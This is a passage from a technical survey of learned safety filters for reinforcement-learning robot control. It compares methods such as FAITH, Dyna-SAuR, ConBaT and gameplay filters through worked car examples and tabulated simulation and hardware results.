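A network's score can curve in either direction. Where it curves upward, the tangent lies below it and the filter corrects more than necessary. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) instead uses a cost network that is convex in the action, which makes the corresponding safety score concave. Repeated gradient steps then can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one. A single linear step would still tend to correct too little, as it does for the car.

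### Weaker corrections when the critics disagree

The formula divides by the gradient, so a nearly flat critic produces enormous corrections. If the shortfall is 0.1 and the slope is 0.01, the formula changes the action by 10, far outside a range of -1 to 1. No action may meet the constraint at all, for example after a hard push. Ju and colleagues therefore let the filter miss the target at a price. It minimizes

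|u - u_task|² + λξ²

subject to

a·(u - u_task) + σξ ≥ s,

where the slack ξ is at least zero, λ is its penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the five critics' predictions. If the task action falls short, the best solution meets the constraint exactly. The change in the action is then some multiple m of a, and the slack is mσ/λ. Substituting both into the constraint gives m = s/(|a|² + σ²/λ), and therefore

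u = u_task + s a / (|a|² + σ²/λ).

When the critics agree, σ is zero and the formula is the same as before. As they disagree more, the denominator grows and the correction shrinks. This avoids large changes to the action based on poor information, but it permits the largest violations where the critics are least certain.

For the car with σ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the correction from u = -1 ends at -0.350 instead of -0.222, and the true Q drops from -0.076 to -0.197. With the published penalty, λ = 1,000, the same uncertainty changes the action by less than 0.001. Slack then matters only where the critic is almost flat, with a slope below roughly σ/32, and even there it provides limited protection. With a slope of 0.01, a shortfall of 0.1 and σ = 0.3, it reduces the correction from 10 to about 5.3, which is still far outside the range. The program contains no actuator limits, so something else has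 to clip the result.

Disagreement also usually makes the filter intervene earlier. The combined score averages the two most pessimistic critics, so disagreement lowers both h and q, but h counts only half in the constraint. With λ = 1,000, this effect should outweigh the slack except where the critic is flat. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement only to make the check stricter, by taking the highest future cost that any critic in the ensemble predicts. Its default shield only makes actions that fail the check less likely, so it can still choose one.

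He and colleagues give a rule for relaxing the constraint without losing safety. Suppose that the learned function violates its defining inequalities by at most ε, and that β, a number below 1, is the fraction in those inequalities. The filter may then lower its requirement by

ε(1 + β)/(1 - β),

provided that the designer enlarges the failure set by requiring an extra margin of 2ε/(1 - β). In their simulated vehicle task, ε was 0.083 and β was 0.1, so the filter could relax by about 0.10 in return for an extra margin of 0.18. They used 0.2. The rule needs an error bound that holds throughout the safe set, which He and colleagues support with a statistical argument from samples. The standard deviation of five critics is not such a bound, because all five can make the same mistake.

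### A simulator or a larger critic

The filter needs q(u), the score after an action it hasn't taken yet. Ju and colleagues compare two ways of getting it. The state critic scores only states, so a simulator predicts the next state and the filter differentiates through both the simulator and the critic. The state-action critic takes the action as an input and predicts the next state's score directly, so it is the only one of the two that suits a system with unknown dynamics at runtime.

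The simulator is MJX, a version of MuJoCo that supports automatic differentiation. Ju and colleagues regard its gradients as accurate and free of extra overhead. However, Paulus, Geist and colleagues show in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) that these gradients can be wrong when hard objects touch. They threw simple shapes onto a surface in MJX and differentiated the final position with respect to the initial velocity. At the default time step of 2 ms, the gradients fluctuated strongly because the steps were too long for such brief contacts. Softer contacts give better gradients, but *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) notes that too much softness distorts how a robot's feet interact with the ground. Paulus and colleagues instead shorten the time steps automatically during contact. The quadruped's filter differentiates through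 only one control step, so errors have less time to build up, but a walking robot touches the ground almost constantly.

The simulator also has to match the robot. As with the car's worn brakes, a correct critic combined with the wrong dynamics can give the wrong correction. The state-action critic learns from what happened after each action, including the effects of varied masses and delays. Its training data must therefore contain the executed action, as in Recovery RL. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about critics in general.

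Adding the action as an input makes the critic harder to learn because, as He and colleagues point out, a function of both state and action covers a larger space and needs many more samples. The state-action filter also has no separate score for the present state, so it uses the score it predicted one step earlier, which doesn't account for any push since then. If that score was 0.9 and a push has reduced the true score to 0.5, the filter still requires a score of 0.7 at the next step, which may be impossible.

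In the appendix, Ju and colleagues compare the two versions over five training runs each. The state-action critic led to more successful runs and higher returns when the robot was pushed, especially on uneven ground. In one run, the critic's score for the state the simulator predicted dropped to about 0.5, although its score for the state that actually followed was close to 1. The filter then changed actions unnecessarily. Because the same critic scored both states, the difference comes from the simulator's error.

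The state-action critic generalized better than the state critic to pushes and new terrain. Under action noise, it did slightly better when the noise was rare but worse when it was frequent. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the state-action critic taking the action as a direct input, which makes it sensitive to large random changes in the action. Strong noise also produces actions that are rare in training, and a network has to extrapolate to these, while a simulator can still calculate the physics.

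### Noise, pushes and uneven ground

The main tests used the state-action critic on a simulated Unitree Go2. The task policy learned to walk on flat ground, with random variations in the robot's physical properties, sensor noise and delays. Ju and colleagues then tested it on flat and uneven ground with two kinds of disturbance. One added noise to the actions, with a standard deviation of half the action range, to imitate a poor task policy. The other suddenly changed the motion of the torso and joints, at double the usual strength. They varied how often each disturbance occurred.

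The paper compares its method with a policy trained by PPO alone and with the same policy filtered by a neural control barrier function. Under action noise, the unfiltered policy began to fail at low noise rates, while both filtered policies succeeded much more often. When the robot was pushed, success rates fell more gradually for all three. The new filter had the highest success rates overall in both tests, and its advantage under action noise was largest on uneven ground. The paper reports these results as curves, without a table of success rates, and includes no test on a real robot. The new method also differs from the baselines in its horizon, ensemble and policy training, so the comparison can't show how much the linear correction contributes.

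Ju and colleagues separately compared the critic with the fall predictor from SafeFall, a system that switches a humanoid robot to a protective policy when the robot is about to fall. They trained a version of the predictor for the quadruped. SafeFall's predictor learns from states early in a run, labelled safe, and states in the last 100 ms before a fall, labelled unsafe.

| Result under pushes | Flat: new critic | Flat: SafeFall | Uneven: new critic | Uneven: SafeFall |
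|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs classified as safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe runs classified as unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Steps of warning before failure | 30.0 | 12.1 | 24.8 | 16.8 |

The new critic missed fewer failures and warned earlier, but raised more false alarms. On flat ground it warned an average of 30 steps (0.6 s) before a fall, earlier than the 25-step horizon that Ju and colleagues recommend. The critic's labels count a state 30 steps before a fall as safe, so the critic sometimes overestimates the risk. The paper also reports accuracies of only 55 to 62 percent for both predictors, but the error rates in its table are much lower than those accuracies imply.

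As critics for the linear filter, the new predictor and SafeFall did about equally well under action noise, and the new predictor did better under pushes. SafeFall's score drops abruptly just before a fall. That is enough to trigger a switch, but it gives a linear correction little slope to use until it is almost too late to prevent the fall.

Ju and colleagues also trained critics with horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. Every horizon improved on the unfiltered policy. With one step, more runs failed under strong disturbances because the filter reacted too late. With 50 steps, the filter intervened more often, earned lower returns and sometimes had a lower success rate. The best compromise was 25 steps, or 0.5 s. A longer horizon makes the labels noisier, since whether the robot falls a second later depends partly on pushes and actions that haven't happened yet. The paper's list of settings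 gives a horizon of 5 steps instead of 25, so it is unclear which value produced the main results.

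## FAITH: a network trained to make the correction

The quadruped's one-step formula is fast, but it is accurate only where the critic is nearly linear around the proposed action. Searching with the full critic avoids that error but requires a lot of computation when there are many controls. In FAITH, Zhang and colleagues train a network to output the correction directly, for robots as complex as a humanoid with 29 joints. Researchers call this amortized optimization because the computation for the search happens once, during training.

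Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, had already trained a network to edit a task policy's actions. Their editor balances expected future violations against lost task reward, using a weight that adapts until the average violation rate meets a target. On 14 simulated tasks, they reached violation rates as low as one in 2,000 time steps. FAITH instead aims for no violations wherever that is possible, and its critic measures the worst future margin.

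### Four networks with separate jobs

- The critic estimates Q(x,u) and learns from the discounted target of the first section.
- The fallback policy, which the paper calls the backup actor, supplies the next action u′ in the critic's target.
- The filter takes the state and the proposal and outputs a correction Δ. The robot executes u_task + Δ, clipped to the action limits.
- The task policy proposes u_task and learns only from the task reward.

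After training, only the task policy and the filter run on the robot.

The critic, fallback and filter learn from a large store of past transitions, while the task policy learns by PPO from new runs. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error bound for a learned safety estimate grows as the share of violations in the data shrinks. This supports keeping old failures in the store, as FAITH does. The fallback policy also controls the robot in part of some training runs, so that the critic learns from the outcomes of the actions used to compute its targets.

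### The loss and its weight

The critic accepts an action if Q(x,u) ≥ δ, where δ is a small buffer. With the sign changed so that positive Q means safe, the filter's loss for one state and one proposal is

|u - u_task|² + λ max{ 0, δ - Q(x,u) },

where u is the executed action. The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalizes an action that fails the critic's test. Zhang and colleagues start with corrections close to zero and raise λ during training. They train on a mixture of recorded and random proposals, so the filter also learns to correct actions that the current task policy would not propose.

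Suppose the car is 2 m from the wall, the proposal is u = -1 and δ is zero. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at u = -0.5, where Q is -0.344, so the car still hits the wall. As λ rises, the lowest-loss action moves toward the edge of the safe range, reaching it at u = -0.14 when λ is about 1.89. Raising λ further changes nothing, because the penalty is zero within the safe range and only the distance to the proposal counts there. A large enough λ therefore gives exactly the nearest acceptable action.

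The weight λ needed is twice the distance from the proposal to that edge, divided by the slope of Q there. The slope is 0.91 for the car. If it were 0.01, λ would have to be about 172. Designers don't know these slopes in advance, so they have to find a large enough weight by trial.

### When no action passes

Suppose the car is only 1 m away, still approaching at 1.5 m/s, and the wall is a painted line that it can cross. Even with full braking, it overruns the line by 12.5 cm, so every action has a negative Q. The nearest acceptable action doesn't exist, but the loss still has a minimum. It is now

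|u - u_task|² + λ(δ - Q(x,u)),

and a larger λ favours actions with a higher Q. These are the actions with the lowest predicted peak harm, which for the car is the deepest point it reaches beyond the line. With λ = 4 and a proposal of -1, the best action is u = 0.5, and the car overruns by 47 cm. From λ = 6.4 upward, the best action is full braking.

Zhang and colleagues bound how far the chosen action can fall short of the least harmful one. Let u_λ be the action that minimizes the loss and u* the action with the highest Q. Since u_λ has the lowest loss,

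|u_λ - u_task|² - λQ(x,u_λ) ≤ |u* - u_task|² - λQ(x,u*).

Moving the Q terms to one side and dropping the first square, which is never negative, gives

λ( Q(x,u*) - Q(x,u_λ) ) ≤ |u* - u_task|² ≤ diam(A)²,

where diam(A) is the greatest distance between any two available actions. The shortfall in Q is therefore at most diam(A)²/λ. For the car, diam(A) is 2, so with λ = 4 the bound is 1 m, while the actual shortfall is 34 cm.

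The bound holds for an exact minimizer of the loss at that state and proposal. The trained network only approximately minimizes the average loss over its training data, so its output for a particular push can be much worse. The bound also applies to the harm the critic predicts, which may differ from the real harm. It weakens as the number of controls grows. If each of 29 joint commands ranges from -1 to 1, diam(A)² is 116, and guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 cm requires a λ of 11,600.

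The discussion above concerns a single critic that accepts no action. With several critics, each can accept some actions and still leave none that they all accept. A later section covers that case.

### Training the task policy through the filter

A common alternative is to subtract a safety penalty from the task reward, such as β times the depth of a violation. If β is small, the policy will still violate the constraint when doing so earns enough reward, but a large β may make it too cautious. The same network also has to learn both goals, and an update that improves one can undo progress on the other.

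FAITH leaves the task reward unchanged and, like Recovery RL, treats the filter as part of the task policy's environment. If the filter prevents the robot from walking straight through a protected area, the policy can learn that a detour earns more reward than repeatedly trying the blocked route. The theorem by Oh and colleagues guarantees that this approach loses no achievable reward when the filter is perfect, but the guarantee does not extend to an imperfect filter such as a trained network.

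In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness of learning through a filter, which they call action aliasing. If the car's filter turns every proposal below -0.14 into -0.14, proposals of -1 and -0.2 earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the policy from one toward the other. The usual remedy is to penalize the size of the correction in the reward. In their tests with a relative of PPO, this helped considerably on a pendulum and a quadrotor and slightly on an energy-management task, but it slightly reduced performance in a navigation task whose best route passes close to obstacles.

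Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, found a larger effect with two humanoid policies that copy reference motions and whose actions pass through a model-based barrier filter. For one policy, training with the filter active reduced the time spent violating constraints only from 23.8 to 19.3 percent. Also giving the policy a description of the nearest constraint reduced it to 5.0 percent, and adding penalties related to the filter reduced it to 1.7 percent. The other policy improved much less, from 14.2 to 11.3 percent with both additions.

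FAITH's humanoid already senses the protected area, so its task policy has the kind of information that helped most in that study. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a correction penalty would also help.

### The double integrator and Safety Gym

The first test system is again the double integrator. The position must stay between -1 and 1, but the reward is highest at -2 and 2, so the task policy can always earn more reward by leaving the safe range. Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times and evaluated it on 4,096 starting states. A violation was unavoidable from 350 of them.

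From the 350 hopeless states, FAITH's mean peak harm was 0.15, the same as the analytically optimal controller's. PPO with a penalty weight of 100 also matched this figure. From the other states, FAITH was always safe and had the highest return of the safe methods, -220.6, compared with -219.4 for the optimal controller. A method that adapts the penalty weight during training gave very different results from one run to the next. A barrier filter that assumed the controller could set the velocity directly performed poorly because it ignored the acceleration limit.

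The second test was the car-circling task from Safety Gym, where every starting state was safe. FAITH had no violations and a return of 19.2, while every baseline had violations. Zhang and colleagues then changed one part of FAITH at a time.

| Version | Double integrator: return | Safe | Car circling: return | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAITH | -220.6 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Task policy trained without the filter | -230.5 | 97.5% | 9.0 | 98.4% |
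| No fallback runs in the data | -221.6 | 83.9% | 18.2 | 97.7% |
| Search over 1,025 sampled actions | -220.7 | 100% | 18.8 | 96.9% |
| Half the maximum λ | -220.5 | 99.99% | 18.5 | 99.5% |
| A quarter of the maximum λ | -208.2 | 0.01% | 19.0 | 95.3% |

Training the task policy without the filter halved the return on the circling task, which is the clearest evidence that the policy has to adapt to the corrections.

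The last row is consistent with the threshold in the car example. Below a certain λ, the action with the lowest loss is still unsafe, and almost every double-integrator run then ended in a violation. The return also rose, because the task policy gets more reward outside the safe range and no penalty for going there. A task policy trained this way can learn to exploit any gap in the filter. But when Zhang and colleagues froze a properly trained filter and trained a new task policy behind it, 99.98 percent of the double-integrator runs and all of the circling runs stayed safe.

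### A humanoid that may fall over

The largest test used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 controlled joints. The robot had to keep its whole body out of a protected area, which could represent the space around a person. The margin was the distance from that area to the nearest of many points on the robot's 31 body parts. The robot sensed the area with a simulated laser scanner that measured distance in 64 directions.

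In Walking-Avoid, the robot started from a safe standing position and followed velocity commands. Push-Avoid added a push at the start. The baseline was a barrier filter that treated the robot as a disc with a 40 cm radius and corrected the velocity command of an ordinary walking policy. A larger gain α let the robot approach the area faster. Each figure comes from 4,096 simulated runs.

| Controller | Walking: safe | Return | Push: safe | Return |
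|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Barrier, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Barrier, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 |
| Barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| Barrier, α = 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 115.5 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In Walking-Avoid, FAITH failed in 2 of the 4,096 runs and kept 97 percent of the unfiltered return. At the same safety rate, the best barrier filter kept 90 percent. With α = 1, the barrier filter had almost the same return as FAITH and failed in 12 runs, so FAITH's advantage is small. The walking policy used with the barrier filter had never trained with that filter, so part of FAITH's advantage may come from training the policy through the filter rather than from FAITH's design.

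After a hard push, the robot may need to step toward the person to stay upright. Zhang and colleagues did not count a fall as a safety failure, because the protected area represented the person, not the robot. FAITH's robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the area, although no reward term encouraged falling in that direction. It also learned to protect its head and hands, but that came from the task reward, which penalized contact forces most heavily there.

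FAITH had the highest safety rate in Push-Avoid, but it led the strictest barrier filter by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Its return was about 30 percent lower than that filter's. In the runs where every controller failed, FAITH's robot intruded an average of 0.153 m into the area, compared with 0.165 m for the best barrier filter. This difference is also small compared with how widely the depth varied between runs.

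Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a real G1, with boxes in place of a person. After a light push, the robot regained its balance without touching the boxes. After a strong push, it fell away from them onto its legs and torso. These tests show that the networks can run on the robot at 50 decisions a second with real sensor data, and that the simulated behaviour can carry over to hardware. How often it does is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues report no success rate or measured harm on the real robot. They also did not measure how sensor noise or delays affect the controller. The margin does not account for the force of an impact, so a light touch and a heavy blow that reach equally far into the protected area count as equally harmful.

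### Speed without a final check

FAITH's network was 18 times faster than the search over 1,025 sampled actions, even on systems with only one or two controls. It was also safer on the circling task, although both used the same critic. The search may have picked actions that the critic overrated, as happened in the racing study. A network trained on many states may smooth out such errors. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the task policy had trained with the network, not the search.

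*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* reports hardware statistics, which FAITH lacks, for a similar network on a robot hand. The network adds corrections to a frozen task policy without using a critic's accept-or-reject test. It earns a reward for each step without a drop, and the reward shrinks as the correction grows. A weight sets how much the reward shrinks, and the operator can change that weight after training.

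The real hand attempted 4,800 goals with four objects. When a motion-capture system tracked the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals, but the share of goals reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 percent. The filter added about 0.6 ms per decision in this setup. With only a depth camera on the wrist, the filter reduced drops from 88 to 46, and 40 of those 46 involved a wineglass.

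In simulation, the correction network reached 91.3 percent of goals with a rubber duck, while a Q-constraint filter with a similar drop rate reached 82.0 percent. However, the network came from the training run that reached the most goals out of three, and three runs averaged 80.4 percent in a separate test. The paper suggests that correcting every action a little suits this task because drops are hard to predict. A seemingly stable object can slip after a barely visible finger movement.

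FAITH executes whatever its network outputs, whereas a sampling filter executes only actions the critic has accepted, unless it has to use the fallback. This difference matters most where a small change in the proposed action makes the nearest safe action jump. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar and any steering command between -0.3 and 0.3 leads to a collision. A proposal slightly to the left should become -0.3, and one slightly to the right should become 0.3. But the network's output changes continuously with the proposal, so for some proposals in between it outputs a command that causes a collision. More training can narrow this range of proposals but can't eliminate it.

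A designer could easily restore the check, because training already produces a critic and a fallback policy. The robot would run the critic once on the corrected action and switch to the fallback if the action failed. This would catch the filter's mistakes but not the critic's, and the robot would always switch to the fallback in a state where no action passes. Zhang and colleagues did not test this version.

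## Using a learned dynamics model: Dyna-SAuR and look-ahead filters

FAITH, like most of the filters described so far, does not predict the next state while the robot runs, and what its networks learned about the robot's motion is fixed once training ends. A dynamics model can generate practice runs during training, so the filter learns from failures that never happen to the real system. At runtime, the model can predict where a proposed action would lead before the system executes it.

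*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, which uses a learned model only for training. *ConBaT* (Meng, Vemprala et al., 2023) looks one step ahead at runtime, while *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu et al., 2024) simulates many steps. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) studies filters whose predictions are wrong.

| System | Model | Use in training | Use at runtime |
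|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-SAuR | Learned ensemble | Generates practice runs | None |
| LatentCBF | Learned world model | Generates practice runs | Only its image encoder |
| ConBaT | Learned world model | Helps the network learn to predict | Merged with the critic into one network |
| Gameplay filter | Physics engine, not learned | Generates practice runs | Simulates the proposal and then the fallback |
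| Cao and Bansal's filter | Learned world model | Generates practice runs | Predicts the next latent state |

### Practising in a model that is only partly right

Dyna-SAuR keeps the learned linear inequality of Lavanakul and colleagues but does the trial and error in a learned dynamics model, where a crash does no harm.

A learned model is accurate only where it has enough data. Elsewhere it may predict escapes that don't exist, and a filter trained in it would learn to rely on them. Dyna-SAuR therefore trains an ensemble of seven networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution over the next state. Their predictions tend to be similar near the training data and to differ more far from it. The method separates this difference from the system's randomness and measures it as an entropy, a number that grows with the spread of a distribution. State-action pairs with an entropy below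 a threshold form the certain set.

The filter must avoid both failure and leaving the certain set. In each practice run it earns a reward of 1 for every step that does neither. The first step that does either ends the run with a penalty of 1/(1 - γ), which is 100 for the published γ of 0.99. If that happens after T good steps, the discounted return is

(1 - 2γ^T) / (1 - γ).

The return is -100 for an immediate failure, zero for a failure after about 69 steps and 100 if the run never fails. Maximizing it therefore postpones failure for as long as possible.

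Suppose the car 2 m from the wall has never driven faster than its current 1.5 m/s. Any acceleration above -0.14 is safe, but every negative acceleration leads to speeds outside the data, so the filter would allow only u ≥ 0. Once the car has collected more data at 1.5 m/s, the networks' predictions might also agree at slightly higher speeds. An acceleration of -0.14 raises the speed to only 1.57 m/s, so the next filter could allow the full safe range.

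### An inequality that always leaves a choice

Lavanakul and colleagues' network outputs the coefficients of the inequality w·u ≥ b directly. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes nothing, so many outputs mean the same thing. Others describe a boundary that lies entirely outside the available actions. The Dyna-SAuR network instead outputs a vector m with one entry per control and a length between 0 and 1. If every control ranges from -1 to 1, the coefficients are

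w = m/|m| and b = (2|m| - 1)‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. The direction of m determines which actions the filter prefers, and its length determines how many it rejects. For the car, m = 0.43 gives w = 1 and b = -0.14, the exact edge of the safe range.

The boundary always passes through the available actions, so the quadratic program always has a solution, but the filter cannot signal that every action is unsafe. To keep the filter from rejecting too many actions, Eisele and colleagues subtract a multiple of |m| from the objective during training. On a cart-pole, a version that output w and b directly never became a reliable filter, even though it was trained in the same kind of model.

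### How the permitted region grows

Dyna-SAuR repeats three stages:

1. Train the ensemble on all the data collected so far.
2. Train a new filter entirely inside the ensemble, until the runs it keeps safe stop getting longer.
3. Train a new task policy behind this filter, using both simulated runs and 40,000 steps on the real system. Add the real steps to the data.

The filter has to work for task policies that don't exist yet, so half of its practice runs use the previous task policy with added noise, and the other half use pure noise. Many runs start in states from shortly before an earlier failure, where the filter still has something to learn. Others start in states that earn a high task reward, where needless restrictions would hurt task performance most.

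The third stage collects data near the edge of the certain set, and this data can make the networks' predictions agree a little beyond that edge. On the cart-pole, the final set extended far past the initial data and included the goal. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, the set grew less and the returns stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues list slow expansion in high-dimensional systems as a limitation.

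The Dyna-SAuR paper tested whether the ensemble's agreement is a good sign of accuracy, using the first five models of one cart-pole run. The error after one step was below 0.01 for every state-action pair tested in the certain set. However, the test covered only two slices of the state space and measured single steps, while a practice run chains many predictions together. The method stops a practice run, without a penalty, when its total uncertainty reaches a limit.

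### CartPole and Walker

The cart had to reach a point 4.1 units from the centre without passing the end of the track at 4.8 or tilting the pole by more than 0.42 radians. Walker, which has 17 state variables and six controls, had to move forward without falling, leaning too far or jumping too high. Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with PPO-Lagrangian, the filter of Lavanakul and colleagues, and Infoprop-Dyna, which trains a task policy in the same kind of model without a filter. They ran each method ten times.

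Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than each of them on both tasks, and no cart-pole run had more than one failure. It had the highest return of the three safety methods on the cart-pole and about the same return as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna had a higher return on both tasks but did not account for safety.

These counts begin after the initial data collection, which used no filter. The cart-pole needed 30,000 initial steps and Walker needed four million, a hundred times as many as one later round on the real system. The Walker data came from a partly trained walking policy with added noise, and every second action was random. The comparison is still fair, because the two baselines that could not use recorded data got the same number of uncounted steps. But a designer whose robot must not fall even during data collection would need another source of four million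 safe steps. The number is so high because the inequality permits half of the action space at a time, and the model has to be reliable for all of those actions.

### One predicted step: ConBaT

ConBaT is an early example of a learned filter that looks ahead at runtime. Its transformer, a network that processes sequences, learns to drive by imitating demonstrations and also learns a world model. A safety critic then learns from whole runs labelled as safe or crashed. The method treats only the last state of a crashed run as unsafe and leaves out the states shortly before it, because nobody knows when the crash became unavoidable.

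If the predicted next state has a negative score, the filter looks for a change Δ to the action that minimizes

λ|Δ| + max{ 0, -C(x, u_task + Δ) },

where C is the predicted score. FAITH's loss has nearly the same two terms, but FAITH trains a network to minimize it in advance. ConBaT runs gradient descent at every step that needs a correction.

In the version that Meng and colleagues recommend, a single merged network takes the state and the action and outputs the next state's score. The network in effect stores an action value, much like a Q-function. They also tested a two-stage version that first predicts the next state and then scores it. In 128 runs with a simulated race car, the merged network had no collisions and the two-stage version had two. That difference is small enough to be chance, since another test of the merged network had one collision. The difference in time is clearer,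 as the runs took 130 s with the merged network and 200 s with the two-stage version.

A third version, trained without a world model, crashed in six runs. This suggests that learning to predict states helps the critic even if the filter never uses the predictions. All three versions crashed far less often than the driving policy alone, which crashed in every run. On one unfamiliar track, though, the recommended version crashed in 61.7 percent of runs. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the critic can be wrong in unfamiliar states and that gradient descent can end in a local minimum.

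### Simulating the escape before accepting the action

A filter that predicts only one step ahead relies on the critic to judge whether the system can still avoid failure from the predicted state. Gameplay filters avoid this reliance by simulating further ahead. For each decision, the filter simulates one step of the task policy and then the fallback policy, while a learned adversary pushes the robot as harmfully as it can. If the simulated robot reaches a target set within H steps without failing first, the filter accepts the task action. Otherwise, it runs the fallback. The target set contains states, such as a stable stance, in which a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.

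The target set matters because a simulation covers only a limited number of steps. Suppose the car speeds up for half a second and then brakes fully. After two steps it is still 0.25 m from the wall, so a filter that only checks for collisions within two steps would accept the action, although the car crashes soon afterwards. A filter that also requires the car to have stopped by then would reject it. If the horizon is too short, this stricter filter also rejects safe actions. Coasting for one step and then braking to a stop takes four steps, so with a horizon of three the filter would forbid coasting.

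Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated quadruped. With the target set, the robot stayed safe in every run even when the horizon was ten steps, but the filter intervened more often. Without the target set, short horizons led to more failures than the unfiltered task policy.

The model here is an ordinary physics engine with the manufacturer's description of the robot, not a learned network. The fallback and the adversary also train in this simulator. A simulation can take longer than one control step, so the filter may decide for several steps at once. While the robot carries out one block of steps, the filter simulates the next.

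Nguyen and colleagues used a real Ghost Robotics S40 quadruped to compare the gameplay filter with a switching filter that relied on the critic alone. In some tests, people tugged on the robot as it walked. In others, it crossed irregular terrain that the simulator didn't include.

| Filter | Safe runs with tugging | Tugs withstood | Safe runs on irregular terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |
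| Critic only | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
| Gameplay | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |

These are small numbers, and nobody can pull a robot in exactly the same way twice, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Larger tests in simulation make the advantage less certain. Over 1,000 games against each of six opponents, the safe rates of the two filters differed by at most seven percentage points, and each filter did better against some opponents.

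One of those opponents was trained specifically to defeat the gameplay filter, and the robot using that filter stayed safe in only 3 percent of games against it. The opponent that the filter simulates can miss the worst push, as can the disturbance network in the Q-constraint filter. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on the method alone in a system whose failure would be catastrophic.

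### The price of a prediction

In the LatentCBF study, Nakamura and colleagues measured the overhead of runtime prediction by comparing two versions of their filter. One predicted the next latent state for each candidate action and scored the result, while the other scored the candidates with Q. The world model had 19 million parameters and ran on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory.

| Candidate actions | Predict, then score | Score with Q |
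|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.7 ms | 0.33 ms |
| 30 | 114.6 ms | 0.32 ms |
| 50 | out of memory | 1.85 ms |
| 3,800 | out of memory | 3.96 ms |
| 7,600 | out of memory | 9.60 ms |

Each additional prediction took nearly 4 ms. Processing all 7,600 candidates in small batches would avoid the memory limit but take about half a minute per action. With 30 candidates, the filter could make fewer than nine decisions a second and would average fewer than two candidates for each of the 19 lines it searches.

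The test rules out searching thousands of actions with this world model, but it doesn't rule out look-ahead in general. A switching filter needs only one prediction per step. In Cao and Bansal's tests on a robot arm, with a different world model and a newer graphics card, three switching filters took 17 to 18 ms per step.

### Stored values and fresh predictions

Q is fast because its predictions are computed in advance, but they become outdated if the system changes. With good brakes, the car 2 m from the wall can coast for half a second and still stop with 12.5 cm to spare. If the brakes wear down to 0.8 m/s², it would overrun by about 16 cm, but coasting would still be classed as safe because the stored Q would still be 0.125.

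Suppose an engineer measures the brakes and corrects the dynamics model. A filter that predicts one step and then applies the old V would still make the same decision about coasting. Coasting doesn't use the brakes, so the predicted next state is unchanged, and the old V is still based on the car being able to stop in time. A filter that simulates the car until it stops would predict the collision and reject the action. Correcting the model therefore improves look-ahead only for the steps that the filter simulates.

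Updating a stored filter requires retraining it. For Dyna-SAuR, one round of filter training takes about 40 minutes on the cart-pole and seven hours on Walker.

New constraints raise the same issue. If someone puts a box 30 cm in front of the wall, a filter that simulates the whole stop only has to check the new margin along the simulated path. It would now reject coasting, because the car would stop 12.5 cm from the wall. But the fallback policy was trained without the box. Full braking also works for the box, but a legged robot's fallback might step into a new obstacle. The filter would then replace rejected actions with fallback actions that are no safer.

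Meng and colleagues changed ConBaT's driving behaviour by retraining only its critic. They declared driving in a straight line unsafe and left the driving policy and the world model unchanged. The simulated car then curved from side to side even in straight corridors. Retraining the critic still required new labelled data.

### When the prediction is wrong

When a filter predicts at runtime, errors in its model affect its decisions directly. If the same model also trained the critic, those errors affect the critic too. Cao and Bansal tested this with a simulated car that drove 1.5 times as fast in one zone as it had in any of the training data. A filter that checks for disagreement within an ensemble did not detect the change, and the car crashed. All the networks had learned the old speed, so they made the same wrong prediction. Similarly, Dyna-SAuR's certain set would not shrink if the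 dynamics changed after training. Its next round of data would include the change, but the filter would offer no protection against it until then.

The adaptive threshold from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* didn't prevent the crash either. In the fast zone, the critic and its target had the same error, so their values still matched for several steps.

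Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the latent state that the encoder computes from the next camera image. The filter uses the recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then takes the lowest safety value it finds within that radius. When the car entered the fast zone, the prediction error jumped, the radius grew and the fallback took over in time. Their guarantee limits how often the error exceeds the radius, but not how often the robot fails. The method can also respond only after an error has appeared.

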